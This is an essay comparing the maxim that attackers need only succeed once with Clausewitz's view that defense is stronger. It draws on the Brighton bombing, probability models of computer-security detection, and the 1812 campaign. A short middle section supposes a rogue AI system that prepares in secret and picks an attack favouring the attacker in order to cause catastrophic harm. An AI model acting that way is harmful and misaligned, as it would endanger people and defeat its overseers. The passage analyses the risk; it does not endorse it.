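# Attacker Initiative and the Strength of Defense

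## Two maxims about attack and defense

The best-known claim that attackers have the advantage comes from the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), the paramilitary group that fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland. On 12 October 1984 it bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton, trying to kill the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. She survived. The IRA's statement afterwards put this down to bad luck and warned her: "we only have to be lucky once – you will have to be lucky always." The republican newspaper Phoblacht's *On This Day, 1984* (2016) reprints the words. Computer security specialists use much the same rule. As the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, puts it in *Core Collapse*, an attacker needs one working path to the objective, while a defender has to block every path.

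Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, held the opposite view, that "the defensive form of war is in itself stronger than the offensive" (Project Gutenberg translation).

The two maxims are about different questions, although they seem to contradict each other and people often quote one to refute the other. The Brighton bombing is a good example of the difference.

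### What happened at Brighton

The IRA spent about two years on the plan. Its members went to the Conservative Party's annual conference in Brighton in 1982, scouted Blackpool, the site of the 1983 conference, and chose to attack in 1984, when the conference would return to Brighton. In mid-September 1984, Patrick Magee, an IRA bomb maker, took room 629 on the sixth floor under a false name, paid £180 for three nights, and hid the bomb behind the side panel of the bath. The bomb stayed there for 24 days on a long time-fuse, according to the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*.

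Uniformed and plainclothes police guarded the hotel during the conference. Before Thatcher arrived, a handler with a police dog searched her suite and other first-floor rooms, but nobody searched the floors above.

The bomb exploded at 2:54 in the morning and dislodged a chimney stack weighing about five tons, which fell through the rooms below. Thatcher was still at work in her suite. The explosion badly damaged her bathroom, which she had left about two minutes earlier. The party reopened its conference at 9:30 that morning. Four days later Viscount Whitelaw, who led the House of Lords, told the House that four people had died and thirty-two had been injured, according to the official record of Parliament (Hansard, 1984). A fifth victim died the following month. In June 1985 police arrested Magee in Glasgow with four other IRA members, who were preparing sixteen bombs in London and English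 seaside towns. Police disabled one that was already in place in a London hotel.

### The terms

An attacker wants to change something against another's will, for example by taking a province, killing a minister, or copying a company's files. A defender wants to keep things as they are. These labels describe each side's aim in a particular contest, not everything it does there. Soldiers defending a position still shoot at their attackers, and Clausewitz pointed out that an army can fight attacking battles within a defensive campaign.

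Initiative is the freedom to decide where, when and how the next clash happens. The other side must then respond. For Clausewitz, a side fights a defensive battle when it leaves the initiative to the enemy and waits for him to appear.

A vector is the route or method by which an attack reaches its target. At Brighton the vector was a bomb on a long timer in a rented room. The attack surface is all the points where somebody could attack. The term comes from computing, and the US standards agency's glossary entry, NIST's *attack surface*, limits it to points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. It also fits buildings and societies fairly well. The Grand Hotel's attack surface included the doors, the deliveries, the staff and every room that a stranger could book. The dog and its handler covered one floor.

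The offense-defense balance compares how much an attacker must spend to succeed with how much a defender must spend to stop the attack. If it takes £1 million of protection to stop a £1,000 attack, the balance favors offense. Real figures are rarely so easy to compare. Probably no more than four people took part in planting the Brighton bomb, and by 1993 London's Metropolitan Police was spending £59 million a year to protect government figures and diplomats. These figures give some idea of the burden on a defender, but they don't form a ratio, because the money protected many people against many possible attackers, and the IRA also had to pay for safe houses, couriers, training and unsuccessful operations.

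Active defense means defense that strikes, hunts, deceives or disrupts the attacker instead of only waiting and blocking. The *Military Dictionary* defines it more narrowly as limited offensive action and counterattacks that deny an enemy a position or a contested area. The glossary in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Active defence* applies the term to measures that make a network more robust, and the agency warns readers not to use it as a synonym for "hacking back", or counterattacking the intruder. The broad sense is the useful one for comparing the two maxims, because Clausewitz's idea of defense included striking back, and he described it as a shield made out of blows.

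### Two different questions

The IRA's maxim is about the chance that at least one attack gets through, while Clausewitz's is about the effort each side needs to win a war. Clausewitz assumed in his argument that the two sides have equal means.

Both maxims can be true of the same conflict. Suppose a defender stops nineteen out of twenty attempts and spends a tenth of what the attacker spends on each. By Clausewitz's measure, the defender is much stronger. But if the attacker makes twenty independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 64 percent, so the IRA's maxim also holds. It holds much less well for an attacker who can make only two attempts, because the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 10 percent.

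Much therefore depends on whether the attempts continue. At the beginning of 2001, the "Real IRA", a splinter group that rejected the Northern Irish peace process, seemed to be counting on repeated attempts. The Irish Times' *Heavily infiltrated 'Real IRA' needs to 'get lucky' only once* lists four attacks that the head of the Northern Irish police attributed to the group over roughly ten days. A mortar bomb fired at an army barracks failed to explode. Two police officers narrowly survived a bomb that exploded under their car. The security forces defused a booby trap at a police station and a 1,000-pound landmine. The list could support either maxim, because the attackers kept getting new chances but also kept failing. The newspaper put their failures down to the number of informers in their ranks. Ten days is also too short a period to estimate either side's odds.

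The two questions also differ in how much a single success matters. Some losses are final, as when a bodyguard stops nineteen assassins but misses the twentieth. Most losses in war are not, because an army can lose a village, a battle or even a capital and keep fighting. The totals across all clashes then matter more than the result of any one. Whether an attacker has to succeed only once therefore depends on what that success would gain.

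At Brighton, the answer depends on which contest one has in mind. The attempt on Thatcher's life came within minutes of success, which would have been irreversible. But the attack was also one event among thousands in the war over Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland would still have been British the next morning if the bomb had killed her. Later judgments divide along this line. The Irish Examiner considered the operation a bungled failure from the IRA's point of view, except as a warning of what the group could do. Magee argued in a 2000 interview, quoted by An Phoblacht, that Britain's strategy had been to contain the war within Northern Ireland and that the bombing destroyed that strategy. He had an obvious interest in thinking so, but his claim is about who was winning the war, and the failure to kill Thatcher does not settle it.

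### Three advantages on each side

"The attacker has the advantage" usually runs together three things that can come apart: surprise, the choice of vector and the choice of timing.

Surprise means that the defender is unready because they did not expect the attack, or did not expect it in that strength at that place. In *On War*, Clausewitz counted surprise among the three main things that decide a battle, along with terrain and attack from several sides, although he thought that in battle the defender had most of the advantage of surprise.

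The choice of vector is the attacker's freedom to pick the route where the defense is weakest. An attacker can have this freedom without surprise. The people in a besieged town know that an enemy is outside, and probably how many men he has, but they still have to guard every stretch of wall because he can choose where to attack.

Choosing the timing lets an attacker wait until guards are tired or the target is somewhere convenient, while the defender has to stay ready even on days when nothing happens. The police had to guard every conference, even though the IRA could let the 1982 and 1983 conferences go by.

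The IRA had all three advantages at Brighton, in different degrees. Surprise was the least complete, since the police knew the IRA was dangerous and had posted guards for that reason, though they did not know about this bomb. The choice of vector mattered more, because the guards were watching a hotel that the attacker had checked out of three weeks before.

On the defender's side the usual list is prepared ground, time and the need only to hold.

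Prepared ground is a place of battle that the defender knows and can arrange beforehand, with walls, locks, alarms, hiding places and rehearsed drills. The advantage goes to whoever prepares the place. The Grand Hotel was a public building, and the IRA prepared it before the police did, so the attacker had the advantage there. The police could have closed the hotel weeks ahead and searched all of it, though this would have had drawbacks. According to Hansard, Whitelaw told the Lords that "total, impregnable security is not compatible with the free society we enjoy". Defenders who must keep a place open to the public deliberately give up part of this advantage.

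Time favors the defender in the sense that delay preserves the status quo, which suits the defender. This is easily confused with the attacker's choice of timing, which is a separate advantage. An attacker who can choose the day of the assault may still be worse off with each day he waits, if he has an army to feed or the defender is building walls. The defender's advantage shrinks when the attacker loses little by waiting. A small clandestine group with no territory to hold can let a year pass and target the next annual conference instead.

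The defender needs only to hold because the two sides have different aims. An attacker has to bring about a change, and a defender has done enough if the change does not occur, so a draw counts as a win for the defense. When the Conservatives reopened their conference at half past nine, for example, they only had to carry on that morning, not defeat the IRA. How much this advantage helps depends again on what is being defended. It helps a lot when a state can lose a building and some of its leaders and still govern, but much less when someone is protecting a single life, or a secret that nobody can take back once it is out.

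Either side can have any of the six advantages. A defender can use surprise by hiding his strength or laying an ambush, and an attacker can prepare the ground, as Magee did when he hid a bomb behind a bath panel. Active defense largely consists of trying to take away some of the attacker's three advantages, by finding him before he is ready or forcing him to move early.

### Why the dispute matters for AI

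Similar disagreements have come up over artificial intelligence. Suppose that very capable AI systems become common and most of them behave well, but one is a rogue, a single actor set on causing catastrophic harm against everyone else's wishes. Some people expect the well-behaved systems to contain it. They argue that there are more good people than bad, so if everyone had a powerful AI system, the good systems would outnumber the bad ones and win. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is among those who doubt this. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he replies that a rogue could choose a method of attack that strongly favors the attacker and prepare in secret.

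The hopeful argument, like Clausewitz's, is about total effort. It holds that the defense has far more resources than the attacking side. Bengio's reply is closer to the IRA's maxim because it concerns a single attack that the defenders fail to stop, at a time and by a method the rogue chooses. Each argument may be right about its own question, so neither side has much success persuading the other by repeating its case. The two sides disagree about whether one success would be final, how many attempts a rogue could make before somebody noticed, and whether the defenders would have prepared in advance. Evidence could in principle bear on all three points.

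People have argued most about the last of these in software, because attackers and defenders can both use AI to search the same programs for weaknesses. The Cloud Security Alliance argues that the mathematics currently favors attackers but may come to favor defenders if they attend to fundamentals, put more security boundaries in an intruder's way, and use AI themselves to reduce the number of potential vulnerabilities. This forecast comes from a model and depends on defenders taking those steps.

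## One success against one detection

The maxim that an attacker needs only one success is easy to write as a formula. Suppose a target has n separate openings, and the defender has left each one unguarded with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that every opening is guarded is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is open is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an attacker has a 5 percent chance of getting through each of twenty openings, the chance of getting through at least one is 64 percent, the same as for twenty attempts against a defender who stops nineteen in twenty. Such a target has a weakest-link defense, which fails as a whole if any one point fails. This kind of defense is hard to improve. To reduce the overall chance from 64 percent to 5 percent, the defender would have to cut the chance at each opening to about 0.26 percent, roughly a twentyfold improvement at all twenty.

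However, 64 percent is the chance that at least one door is open, and the attacker still has to find it. An attacker who can try all twenty doors without anyone noticing will get in 64 percent of the time. An attacker who must pick one door blindly will get in 5 percent of the time, however many doors there are. Nearly all of the advantage in the maxim therefore comes from being able to search.

### The defender's dilemma

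Security specialists call this predicament the defender's dilemma. The phrase is now closely tied to the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, because of its computer security study *The Defender's Dilemma* (Libicki, Ablon and Webb, 2015), but it is older than that study. In the blog post *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, Bejtlich (2009), a specialist in detecting intruders, already assumed that everyone knew the term. It also appears in a section heading of *Writing Secure Code*, a Microsoft manual for programmers from the early 2000s, as listed by the publisher O'Reilly.

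In the manual's version, the defender must defend every point while the attacker picks the weakest. The defender also can defend only against known attacks, must be constantly vigilant, and must play by the rules. Only the claim about defending every point corresponds to the formula. In IEEE's review of *Writing Secure Code*, the reviewer objected to the claim about known attacks, calling it an example of what goes wrong when engineers lack a basis for their design. The objection seems fair, because a program that never runs code from outside will block many attacks that its designers had never heard of.

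Libicki and colleagues interviewed eighteen chief information security officers and reported a general feeling that attackers had the advantage and would keep it. They then modeled 1,024 imaginary organizations in which an attacker tries every computer and every connected device, and each resists or fails independently of the rest. A computer resists with probability 0.9997, and a device such as a phone or a smart thermostat with probability 0.99985. Even so, the share of organizations that keep the attacker out falls from 89 percent of small ones to 71 percent of medium-sized ones, 36 percent of large ones and 5 percent of very large ones. Each step up in size triples the effective number of machines, which cubes the chance that all of them resist.

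These percentages follow from inputs that the researchers chose, and Libicki and colleagues warned that the data to validate such a model did not exist. The model also leaves out the attackers' decisions, so no attacker in it runs out of money, gives up, or worries about leaving traces.

### Attacks that take several steps

Getting in is often only the start of an attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) describes an intruder who has to communicate with a victim's machine without triggering the firewall, install software without triggering the antivirus program, and send data out without triggering a system that looks for unusual behavior. A mistake at any stage could ruin the attack. This approach, called defense in depth, uses several layers of defense, all of which an attacker must pass.

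If an attack takes k steps, and the defender notices each step with probability d, the chance of completing all of them unnoticed is

(1 − d)^k

An attacker who has to take ten steps, with a 10 percent chance of detection at each, has a 35 percent chance of completing them all undetected. If the attacker first has to find one of the twenty openings, with a 64 percent chance of doing so, the overall chance of success is about 22 percent. If the attacker has to choose an opening blindly, it is under 2 percent.

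The result is sensitive to d. If the defender notices each step only 1 percent of the time, the attacker completes all ten steps unnoticed about 90 percent of the time. At 30 percent, the attacker's chance falls to about 3 percent. Layers that catch very little therefore don't help much, even in combination. Libicki and colleagues give the example of three security tools that individually let through 95, 96 and 98 percent of attacks and together still let through 89.4 percent.

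The number of steps also matters, and some attacks have only one. Lohn's example is Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read private information from web servers. Those servers gave users direct access to their own data and often held other users' data too, so an attacker had few further defenses to pass. With one step instead of ten, the 22 percent in the earlier example becomes 58 percent.

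### What the formulas take for granted

The 64 percent figure holds only if the attacker can search without effort and without being seen. Sometimes this is realistic. Bejtlich's *The Problem with Automated Defenses* (2009) argues that automated defenses are the easiest to penetrate because an intruder can test attacks against them repeatedly until one works. An intruder with a copy of the same product can do this at home. But searching takes work. Guido's *C2* (2014), a message to a security mailing list, challenges the defender's dilemma because attackers have limited resources and cannot pursue every possible opening equally, so they have to settle on methods that work in the most situations.

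A large attack surface is dangerous mainly when an attacker can explore it undetected. Suppose the attacker tries the twenty openings one at a time, and each try at a guarded opening carries a 10 percent chance that the defender notices and ends the campaign. This risk lowers the attacker's chance of getting in from 64 percent to about 33 percent. More openings then hardly help the attacker. With a hundred of them, the chance is still only about 34 percent, compared with over 99 percent if the search is silent.

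Both formulas also treat events as independent, which they often are not. If all twenty openings depend on the same software, so that all are open or none are, and each still has a 5 percent chance of being open, the chance of finding a way in is 5 percent rather than 64. The shared flaw makes a way in less likely, but an attacker who finds it gets through every opening. Shared components are common, and Lohn lists Heartbleed among several cases in which large parts of the digital world relied on one vulnerable component.

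Dependence among the defender's alarms, by contrast, helps the attacker. Ten alarms that all rely on one monitoring system amount to a single alarm if an attacker has learned to evade that system. In the example, the attacker's chance of passing all ten steps would then rise from 35 percent to as much as 90 percent.

The maxim also rests on the assumption that an attacker loses nothing by failing and can simply try again, as a burglar who finds one door locked can try the next. Lohn partly agrees, arguing that an attacker loses little from a failed attempt unless it reveals techniques or equipment that defenders can then watch for. An intruder who has spent months preparing an unusual method may lose it the first time someone sees it used.

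The attacker's goal also matters, and for some goals the claim that he needs to succeed "only once" is wrong. Lohn points out that an intruder who wants to stay inside a network may have to succeed many times, once for each time the defenders find him and throw him out. An attacker working to a deadline has a similar problem, since a few defensive successes may delay him until the crisis has passed.

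The last assumption is that nobody can stop an attack once it has begun. Under the first formula, the defender loses as soon as the attacker gets in, although most buildings and networks have further defenses inside.

### The intruder's dilemma

Bejtlich built his reply to the maxim on this point. His "Intruder's Dilemma" is that the defender needs to detect only one indicator of an intruder's presence to start responding. It applies even to a single computer, because one break-in leaves various kinds of evidence, and more strongly as the intruder spreads to other machines. In his words, "perversely, the bigger the incident, the more likely someone is going to notice." In the formula, a larger attack means a larger k.

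David Bianco, another specialist in detecting intruders, made the same argument in a conference talk, *Five Lies and a Truth*. Bianco (2021) called the defender's dilemma "actively harmful", a wrong premise that leads to bad decisions and wasted resources. In a later version of the talk, Bianco (2022) countered it with an "Attacker's Dilemma", in which attackers have to get their entire attack right and defenders need to detect them only once. He based this on models that divide an attack into stages, each of which gives the defender another chance. The security research firm Securosis concluded that the old maxim holds if defenders care only about stopping the first entry. If they aim to detect and contain attacks, the attacker has to get more right with every extra barrier or monitor.

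The reversed maxim has hidden assumptions too, and Bejtlich acknowledged the main one, that detection depends on how much of the network the defender can see. The security team often can't control this because other departments own the computers. When nobody looks at the evidence, d is zero, and detection becomes no more likely as the attacker takes more steps. At Brighton, nobody searched the right room, though one search might have ended the plot.

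How long an intruder stays also matters. In *Incident Detection Paradigms*, Bejtlich (2009) called it defeatist to think that some intruders are too crafty to detect, because intruders generally cannot hide perfectly and forever, but he conceded that short stays are harder to detect. The argument is therefore much stronger against a spy who wants to read a company's mail for a year than against someone who needs ten minutes to wipe its disks.

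Neither maxim has displaced the other. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) present both in an *International AI Safety Report* update on how AI might affect computer security. They write that attackers may need only one critical flaw, while defenders would have to find and patch every flaw to guarantee security, but that attackers commonly have to take several actions, each of which could be detected. In October 2025 they considered it unclear which side AI would favor.

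### Attackers who weigh the risk

Detection lets the defender interrupt an attack, and the risk of detection can also deter an attacker from starting one. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell formalized this idea of deterrence in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*.

Aumann and Lindell studied secure computation, in which several parties who distrust each other calculate a joint result, such as the winner of an auction, without revealing their private information. Researchers had usually assumed either a "semi-honest" adversary, which follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees, or a "malicious" one, which may do anything. Protection against semi-honest adversaries takes little computation but is weak, and protection against malicious ones was too slow for most practical uses. Aumann and Lindell proposed a covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does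 not want to get caught. They thought this described many companies, politicians and game players.

The deterrence factor ε measures the protection they offer against it. If a party tries to cheat, the honest parties detect this with probability at least ε. The definition has to cover only runs in which a party tries to cheat, because a party that cheats in only one run out of a hundred leaves nothing to detect in the other ninety-nine.

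In the basic method, one party prepares two scrambled copies of the calculation, and the other opens one at random to check that it was prepared correctly. A party that tampers with one copy has a 50 percent chance of being caught, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, ε rises to 9/10. Under the weakest version of the definition, the two-copy method takes only about twice the work of a protocol that is secure against semi-honest adversaries.

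Whether a given ε is high enough depends on the stakes. Let G be what the adversary gains from an undetected success and L what it loses on detection, and suppose that detection also denies it the gain. It does better by attacking only if

(1 − ε)G > εL

At ε = 1/2 the gain has to exceed the loss, and at ε = 9/10 it has to be more than nine times the loss. In the ten-step attack above, the chance of detection is about 65 percent, so by the same calculation an attacker who is already inside should go ahead only if the gain from success is more than about 1.9 times the loss from detection.

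This kind of deterrence fails when L is small. An attacker whom nobody can identify or punish, or who is ready to die, loses little if detected, so even a poor chance of success may be worth taking. Aumann and Lindell also stressed that their guarantee does not rule out successful cheating. An adversary that takes the risk may still get the private information it wanted. That may be acceptable in an auction, but it is much less acceptable where one success would do irreversible harm.

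### Detection in time

Bejtlich's wording, unlike the slogan versions, shows a difference between the attacker's one success and the defender's one detection. The success achieves the attacker's goal, but the detection only starts a response. If the response comes too late, the defender learns about the attack without preventing it.

The chain formula can include this delay. Suppose the attacker can complete r more steps between an alarm and the defender's response. Detection then helps only during the first k − r steps, and the attacker succeeds with probability (1 − d)^(k − r). In the ten-step example, an immediate response leaves the attacker a 35 percent chance. A response that takes five steps' worth of time raises that to 59 percent, and one that takes eight raises it to 81 percent, even though the chance of detection at each step is the same. Bejtlich himself came to emphasize speed.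 Securosis' *Making Bets* quotes his view that "keeping the bad guys out" is a failed concept, and that the question is how fast a defender can detect and correct failures.

Defenders have some control over this race because they can slow the attacker as well as speed themselves up. Lohn mentions lockouts after too many wrong passwords, and suggests that systems could hold large file transfers or mass encryption until a person approves them. Such delays also interrupt ordinary work. Fast automatic responses carry a different risk. Shutting down a service or wiping a machine does needless harm when the alarm is false, and an attacker who can trick the system into doing so may not need to do anything else. Lohn expects AI to speed up both sides. Each layer of defense will protect more if AI shortens detection and expulsion more than it shortens the attacker's path through the layers, and less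 if it does the opposite.

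## Clausewitz's argument that defense is the stronger form of war

Clausewitz's claim concerns battles and wars in which both sides keep fighting after the first clash. He made his case in Book VI of *On War*, on defense, and Book VII, on attack. Book VII was still a collection of sketches when he died in 1831, and it is labeled as such in the Project Gutenberg translation.

By "stronger" Clausewitz meant that, with equal means, the defender has the easier task. He did not mean that defenders usually win or that armies should prefer to defend.

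### Keeping is easier than taking

In Book VI, chapter 1, Clausewitz defines defense as warding off a blow and says that waiting for the blow is what distinguishes it. He argues that preserving something is easier than acquiring it, because any time the attacker loses through fear, idleness or misjudgment benefits the defender, who "reaps where he has not sowed." He saw the same advantage in lawsuits, where it helps to be the party already in possession. He thought such delays had saved Prussia from ruin more than once in the Seven Years' War (1756–1763), when Frederick the Great faced Austria, Russia and several other powers.

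Although defense is the stronger form, it has only a "negative" object, to prevent a loss. A successful defender keeps what he had but doesn't gain the territory and resources that help a conqueror carry on the war. Clausewitz therefore advised a side to defend only until it is strong enough to attack. He thought a war naturally begins with defense and ends with attack, since a successful defense usually improves the defender's position.

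Clausewitz also argued from the way generals behave. He reasoned that nobody would ever defend if attack were both the stronger and the more rewarding form. He also observed that generals with armies in two regions attacked with the stronger army and defended with the weaker, and he knew of none who had done the reverse. Since they did this even though they were inclined to attack, he took it as a sign that they too considered defense stronger.

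### Surprise, ground and attack from several sides

In chapter 2 Clausewitz compares attackers and defenders in battle on surprise, ground and attack from several sides. He argues that the defender has all of the advantage of ground and most of the advantage of the other two. He leaves out numbers, courage and discipline because they help attackers and defenders equally.

Clausewitz argues that surprise in battle favors the defender, although people usually think of it as the attacker's weapon. He defines it as confronting the enemy at some point with many more troops than he expected there. The attacker can do this once, with his whole force against the defender's whole force, while the defender can do it until the fight ends by keeping part of his army out of sight and using it against one part of the attacking force after another.

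Suppose four columns attack a ridge at dawn. The hour may surprise the defenders, but by mid-morning they know where all four columns are, while the attackers still don't know what is behind the ridge. The defenders can send their reserve against the left column, and later against one that has advanced too far ahead of the others, with little warning to either.

The difference arises because an attacker has to approach by roads and paths, where the defender can watch him, while the defender can stay hidden almost until the decisive moment. Clausewitz thought scouting had become nearly useless against a well-concealed army, and in chapter 12 he wrote that the best defensive position is one whose strength the enemy cannot see. This reasoning fails when an attacker can study the position beforehand and hide his own approach, as the IRA did at the Grand Hotel.

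Attack from several sides works in a similar way. The attacker is already moving, so he can more easily surround the defender's whole army and threaten its retreat. Once the fighting has started, though, the defender is better placed to hit parts of the attacking force from two or three directions. Terrain also helps the defender, because steep slopes and marshes slow the attacker, woods hide the defender's troops, and even ordinary country favors the side that knows it.

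### The advantages of fighting at home

Chapter 3 deals with whole campaigns. Clausewitz keeps the three factors from chapter 2 and adds the theater of war (the region where the armies operate, with its fortresses and stores), the support of the people, and moral forces such as confidence and fear.

Surprise helps the attacker more in a campaign than in a battle, and a surprise at the start can end the war at one stroke. But Clausewitz thought this did little to change the balance between attack and defense, because it depends on the defender making a serious and uncommon mistake.

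Clausewitz was similarly unworried by the attacker's choice of route. He argued that the defender can keep his army together instead of spreading it thinly across every road into the country. If the enemy comes by another road, the defender can march there a few days later with his whole force, and in most cases the enemy will come looking for him anyway. Clausewitz admitted an exception for cases where the enemy might use an undefended road to reach the capital, an important depot or an unprepared fortress. This exception is large because it covers every case in which an attacker can do decisive harm before the defender arrives.

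An attacker can also invade from several directions at once, but over long distances his separate armies cannot easily help one another. A defender between them has shorter distances to cover and can meet them one at a time.

The defender's advantage is plainer in the theater of war. An invader moves away from his fortresses and depots and has to leave garrisons along the way, while the defender stays close to his supplies. In chapter 6 Clausewitz argues that a fortress that endures a siege is worth more than one so strong that nobody attacks it, because a siege uses up the enemy's troops.

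The same chapter describes how the population helps the defender. An invader must use soldiers to extract food and transport that the defender gets through ordinary obedience to the state. The defender also gets better information. Clausewitz points out in *Excerpts from On War* that every patrol and sentry depends on local people for news of the enemy. At the extreme, as in Spain's war against Napoleon, the people do much of the fighting.

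Defenders can also hope for allies, because other states generally have an interest in preserving the existing order. Poland was the obvious counterexample, since three neighbors had divided it and no other state went to war to stop them. Clausewitz answered that one case does not disprove a tendency, and that Poland had long been unable to defend itself. His answer weakens the point, since it means outside help goes mostly to defenders who can already resist.

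Clausewitz did not think moral forces gave either attack or defense an advantage. In his view, attackers benefit from panic and disorder in the enemy's ranks, but usually only after winning the decisive clash. He accepted that knowing they are attacking raises troops' morale somewhat, but thought the effect of victory or defeat soon outweighed this.

### The culminating point of the attack

Clausewitz thought the attacker's chief disadvantage was that any attack that does not lead directly to peace must end in defense. The attacker has to stop to rest, wait for supplies and guard the roads behind him, and meanwhile he must defend himself in a bad place. In Book VII, chapter 2, Clausewitz contrasts a defender in a position he knows and has prepared with an invader who has groped his way into camp, and says that during a longer halt the invader's situation is "like that of a bird on a tree".

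Meanwhile, the invader's strength shrinks. Chapter 4 of Book VII lists the causes, which include battle losses, sickness, sieges, the need to guard captured country, the growing distance from reinforcements, flagging effort and the loss of allies. The defender loses strength too, but rarely faster than the invader, in Clausewitz's view.

Most attacks therefore reach what Clausewitz calls, in chapter 5, a culminating point, where the attacker has just enough force left to stay on the defensive and wait for peace. If he goes further, the balance turns against him, and the enemy's reaction is usually more violent than the original attack.

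Clausewitz noticed that this seems to contradict the rest of his theory. If defense is the easier form, an army that is still strong enough to attack ought to be more than strong enough to defend. But an invader who has to defend is on unfamiliar ground, far from his fortresses, among people who help his enemy, so he has few of the advantages that make defense strong.

An invader can advance longer before reaching the culminating point if he needs fewer troops to hold his gains. Suppose, hypothetically, that he starts with twice the defender's strength and loses 10 percent of his remaining force every week, while the defender's strength stays the same. If he could hold his gains with half the defender's numbers, as a well-placed army at home might, he could advance for about thirteen weeks. If he needed equal numbers, he could advance for about six and a half.

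A real commander doesn't know these figures and has to guess. Klauss (2026), in *On Defense and Offense*, observes that Clausewitz gave no method for finding the point and expected commanders to miss it more often than not. Timid commanders stop before the attack has gained enough to be worthwhile, and enterprising ones go too far.

### Napoleon in Russia

Clausewitz's main example is the campaign of 1812. On 24 June, Napoleon crossed the Niemen, on the Russian frontier, with about half a million men in all. Clausewitz gives the following figures for the central force, which Napoleon led to Moscow.

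| Place | Men in the central force |
|---|---|
| The Niemen, 24 June | 301,000 |
| Vitebsk | 250,000 |
| Smolensk, 15 August | 182,000 |
| Borodino, three weeks later | 130,000 |
| Moscow, a week after Borodino | about 90,000 |

Napoleon had detached only about 13,500 of the missing men for other duties. Of the 105,500 lost by the time the army reached Smolensk, Clausewitz attributed at most 10,000 to battle. For the whole advance to Moscow, he attributed less than a third of the losses to battle. Most of the other men fell sick or could not keep up. Clausewitz blamed the huge number of men moving along a single road, the shortage of supplies, and an enemy who retreated without fleeing. The weather and the pace were not to blame, since it was summer, the roads were mostly sandy, and the army took 82 days to cover about 600 miles, with two long halts.

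The figures are rough. Elsewhere he put 120,000 men at Borodino, and his running total of losses implies more than 140,000, but the decline is steep by any of these counts.

The French started with more than twice as many men as the Russians. By Borodino the two armies were about equal, and near Moscow the Russians gained a clear superiority. After that, even a French victory at Maloyaroslavets could not change the outcome. Clausewitz concluded that the invader's own efforts had ruined him far more than Russian weapons had. He still thought the Russian army was necessary, because the French could have spread out and found food if no enemy had stood in the way.

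Retreating also gave the Russians some of the initiative. In chapter 25 of Book VI, Clausewitz explains that an undefeated army in retreat chooses the route and the campsites, eats the food along the way, and destroys the bridges behind it. The pursuer has to find out what his enemy is doing and adapt.

The Russians had not planned any of this. They kept retreating because each time they prepared to fight, they decided they were still too weak. At headquarters in Vilna, an influential group had wanted to fight at the frontier, with 80,000 men against 300,000, so that no enemy would enter Russia unpunished. They expected to lose, but thought the defeat would be like many others. Clausewitz was certain it would have changed the whole campaign, because a beaten army loses far more men in a retreat than one that withdraws by choice.

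In a deep retreat, the defender loses provinces, towns and stores, and the retreat frightens people who cannot tell a plan from a rout. In chapter 8, Clausewitz says such a defender "borrows", gaining strength now by giving up some of it later. He also lists the conditions that make the method work: great distances, thinly cultivated country, a loyal and warlike people, and bad weather. Russia had all of these, and he says the campaign there showed the effects as if through a magnifying glass. He also cites smaller examples, such as the French marshal Masséna's failed winter campaign in Portugal in 1810–11.

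The campaign is better evidence that long advances wear armies out than that defense is stronger in general. When the Russians chased the French westward, their own army shrank from 120,000 men near Kaluga to 30,000 at Vilna, and few of the men it lost fell in battle. The Russians could withstand these losses only because the French were in an even worse state.

### Striking back

Clausewitz thought defense required striking back as well as waiting, so he described it as a shield made of blows. In chapter 5 he called a swift change to the offensive the most brilliant moment of defense. A defender who wins an important advantage and does not use it exposes himself to a second attack.

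In Chapter 8, Clausewitz describes four ways to defend a region. The defender can attack the enemy as soon as he enters, wait near the frontier and attack when he comes close, wait in a strong position until the enemy assaults it, or withdraw into the interior. Each takes more patience than the one before, gives the attacker more time to weaken or lose his nerve, and means giving up more territory. With any of the first three, a standoff counts as success because the attacker has not taken what he came for. A standoff is not enough after a withdrawal into the interior, because the enemy may then hold everything he wanted, and the defender must eventually act to get it back.

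The best time to counterattack is when waiting no longer helps the defender. Delay helps him as long as the attacker grows weaker and he grows stronger, but eventually his own losses of territory and resources outweigh that benefit, and he has to force a decision. Frederick the Great struck very early at Hohenfriedberg in 1745, when he attacked the Austrians as they came down from the Silesian mountains with their strength intact. At Torres Vedras, outside Lisbon, the Duke of Wellington waited in a fortified camp until hunger and bad weather forced Masséna to retreat.

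Clausewitz counted the counterattack as part of defense. This makes defense look stronger, because when an army waits, wins and then invades its enemy, both the initial defense and the invasion count as defense. He included the counterattack because it draws on the advantages built up by waiting, which an army that planned only to block would waste.

### Is the claim true by definition?

A small aim is easier to achieve than a large one. If defending only means fighting for the smaller aim, then of course it takes less effort, but a general cannot use this to judge whether a hill is easier to hold than to capture.

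Klauss describes how Clausewitz came to define attack and defense by their aims. Clausewitz first defined defense by waiting, but had to admit that attackers wait too. The superiority of defense also seemed to depend on outside factors such as time, geography and numbers. He later defined attack as action with a positive aim and defense as action with a negative one, self-preservation, which demands less effort. Klauss considers the later theory sound. It is more consistent, but it also brings the claim that defense is stronger closer to a tautology.

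The objection doesn't refute chapters 2 and 3, where Clausewitz compares two sides fighting over the same thing. Whether a reserve behind a ridge can surprise the attackers depends on the terrain, the weapons and what each side can see. An attacker with aerial photographs of the ridge would have much less to fear from the reserve. The claims in these chapters have content because they could be false, but for the same reason they hold in some wars and fail in others.

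*On War* contains an argument from aims, which is nearly always true but not very informative, and an argument from circumstances, which is much more informative but has exceptions. *Righteous Resistance* (2025), an article in *War in History*, concludes that Clausewitz did not prove defense to be inherently stronger, and that its merits depend largely on the defender's political circumstances. The lists in chapters 3 and 6 support this conclusion because they include popular support and allies. A government cannot count on either if its own people hate it and its neighbors would be glad to see it fall.

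### The generals who disagreed

German officers came to revere Clausewitz after the wars of 1866 and 1870, but many of them rejected his claim that defense is the stronger form of war. Michael Howard's *Clausewitz* traces the dispute. Helmuth von Moltke, who directed Prussia's victories over Austria and France, compromised by planning to take the offensive in the campaign as a whole but fight defensively in battle, because his armies' new breech-loading rifles were most effective in defense.

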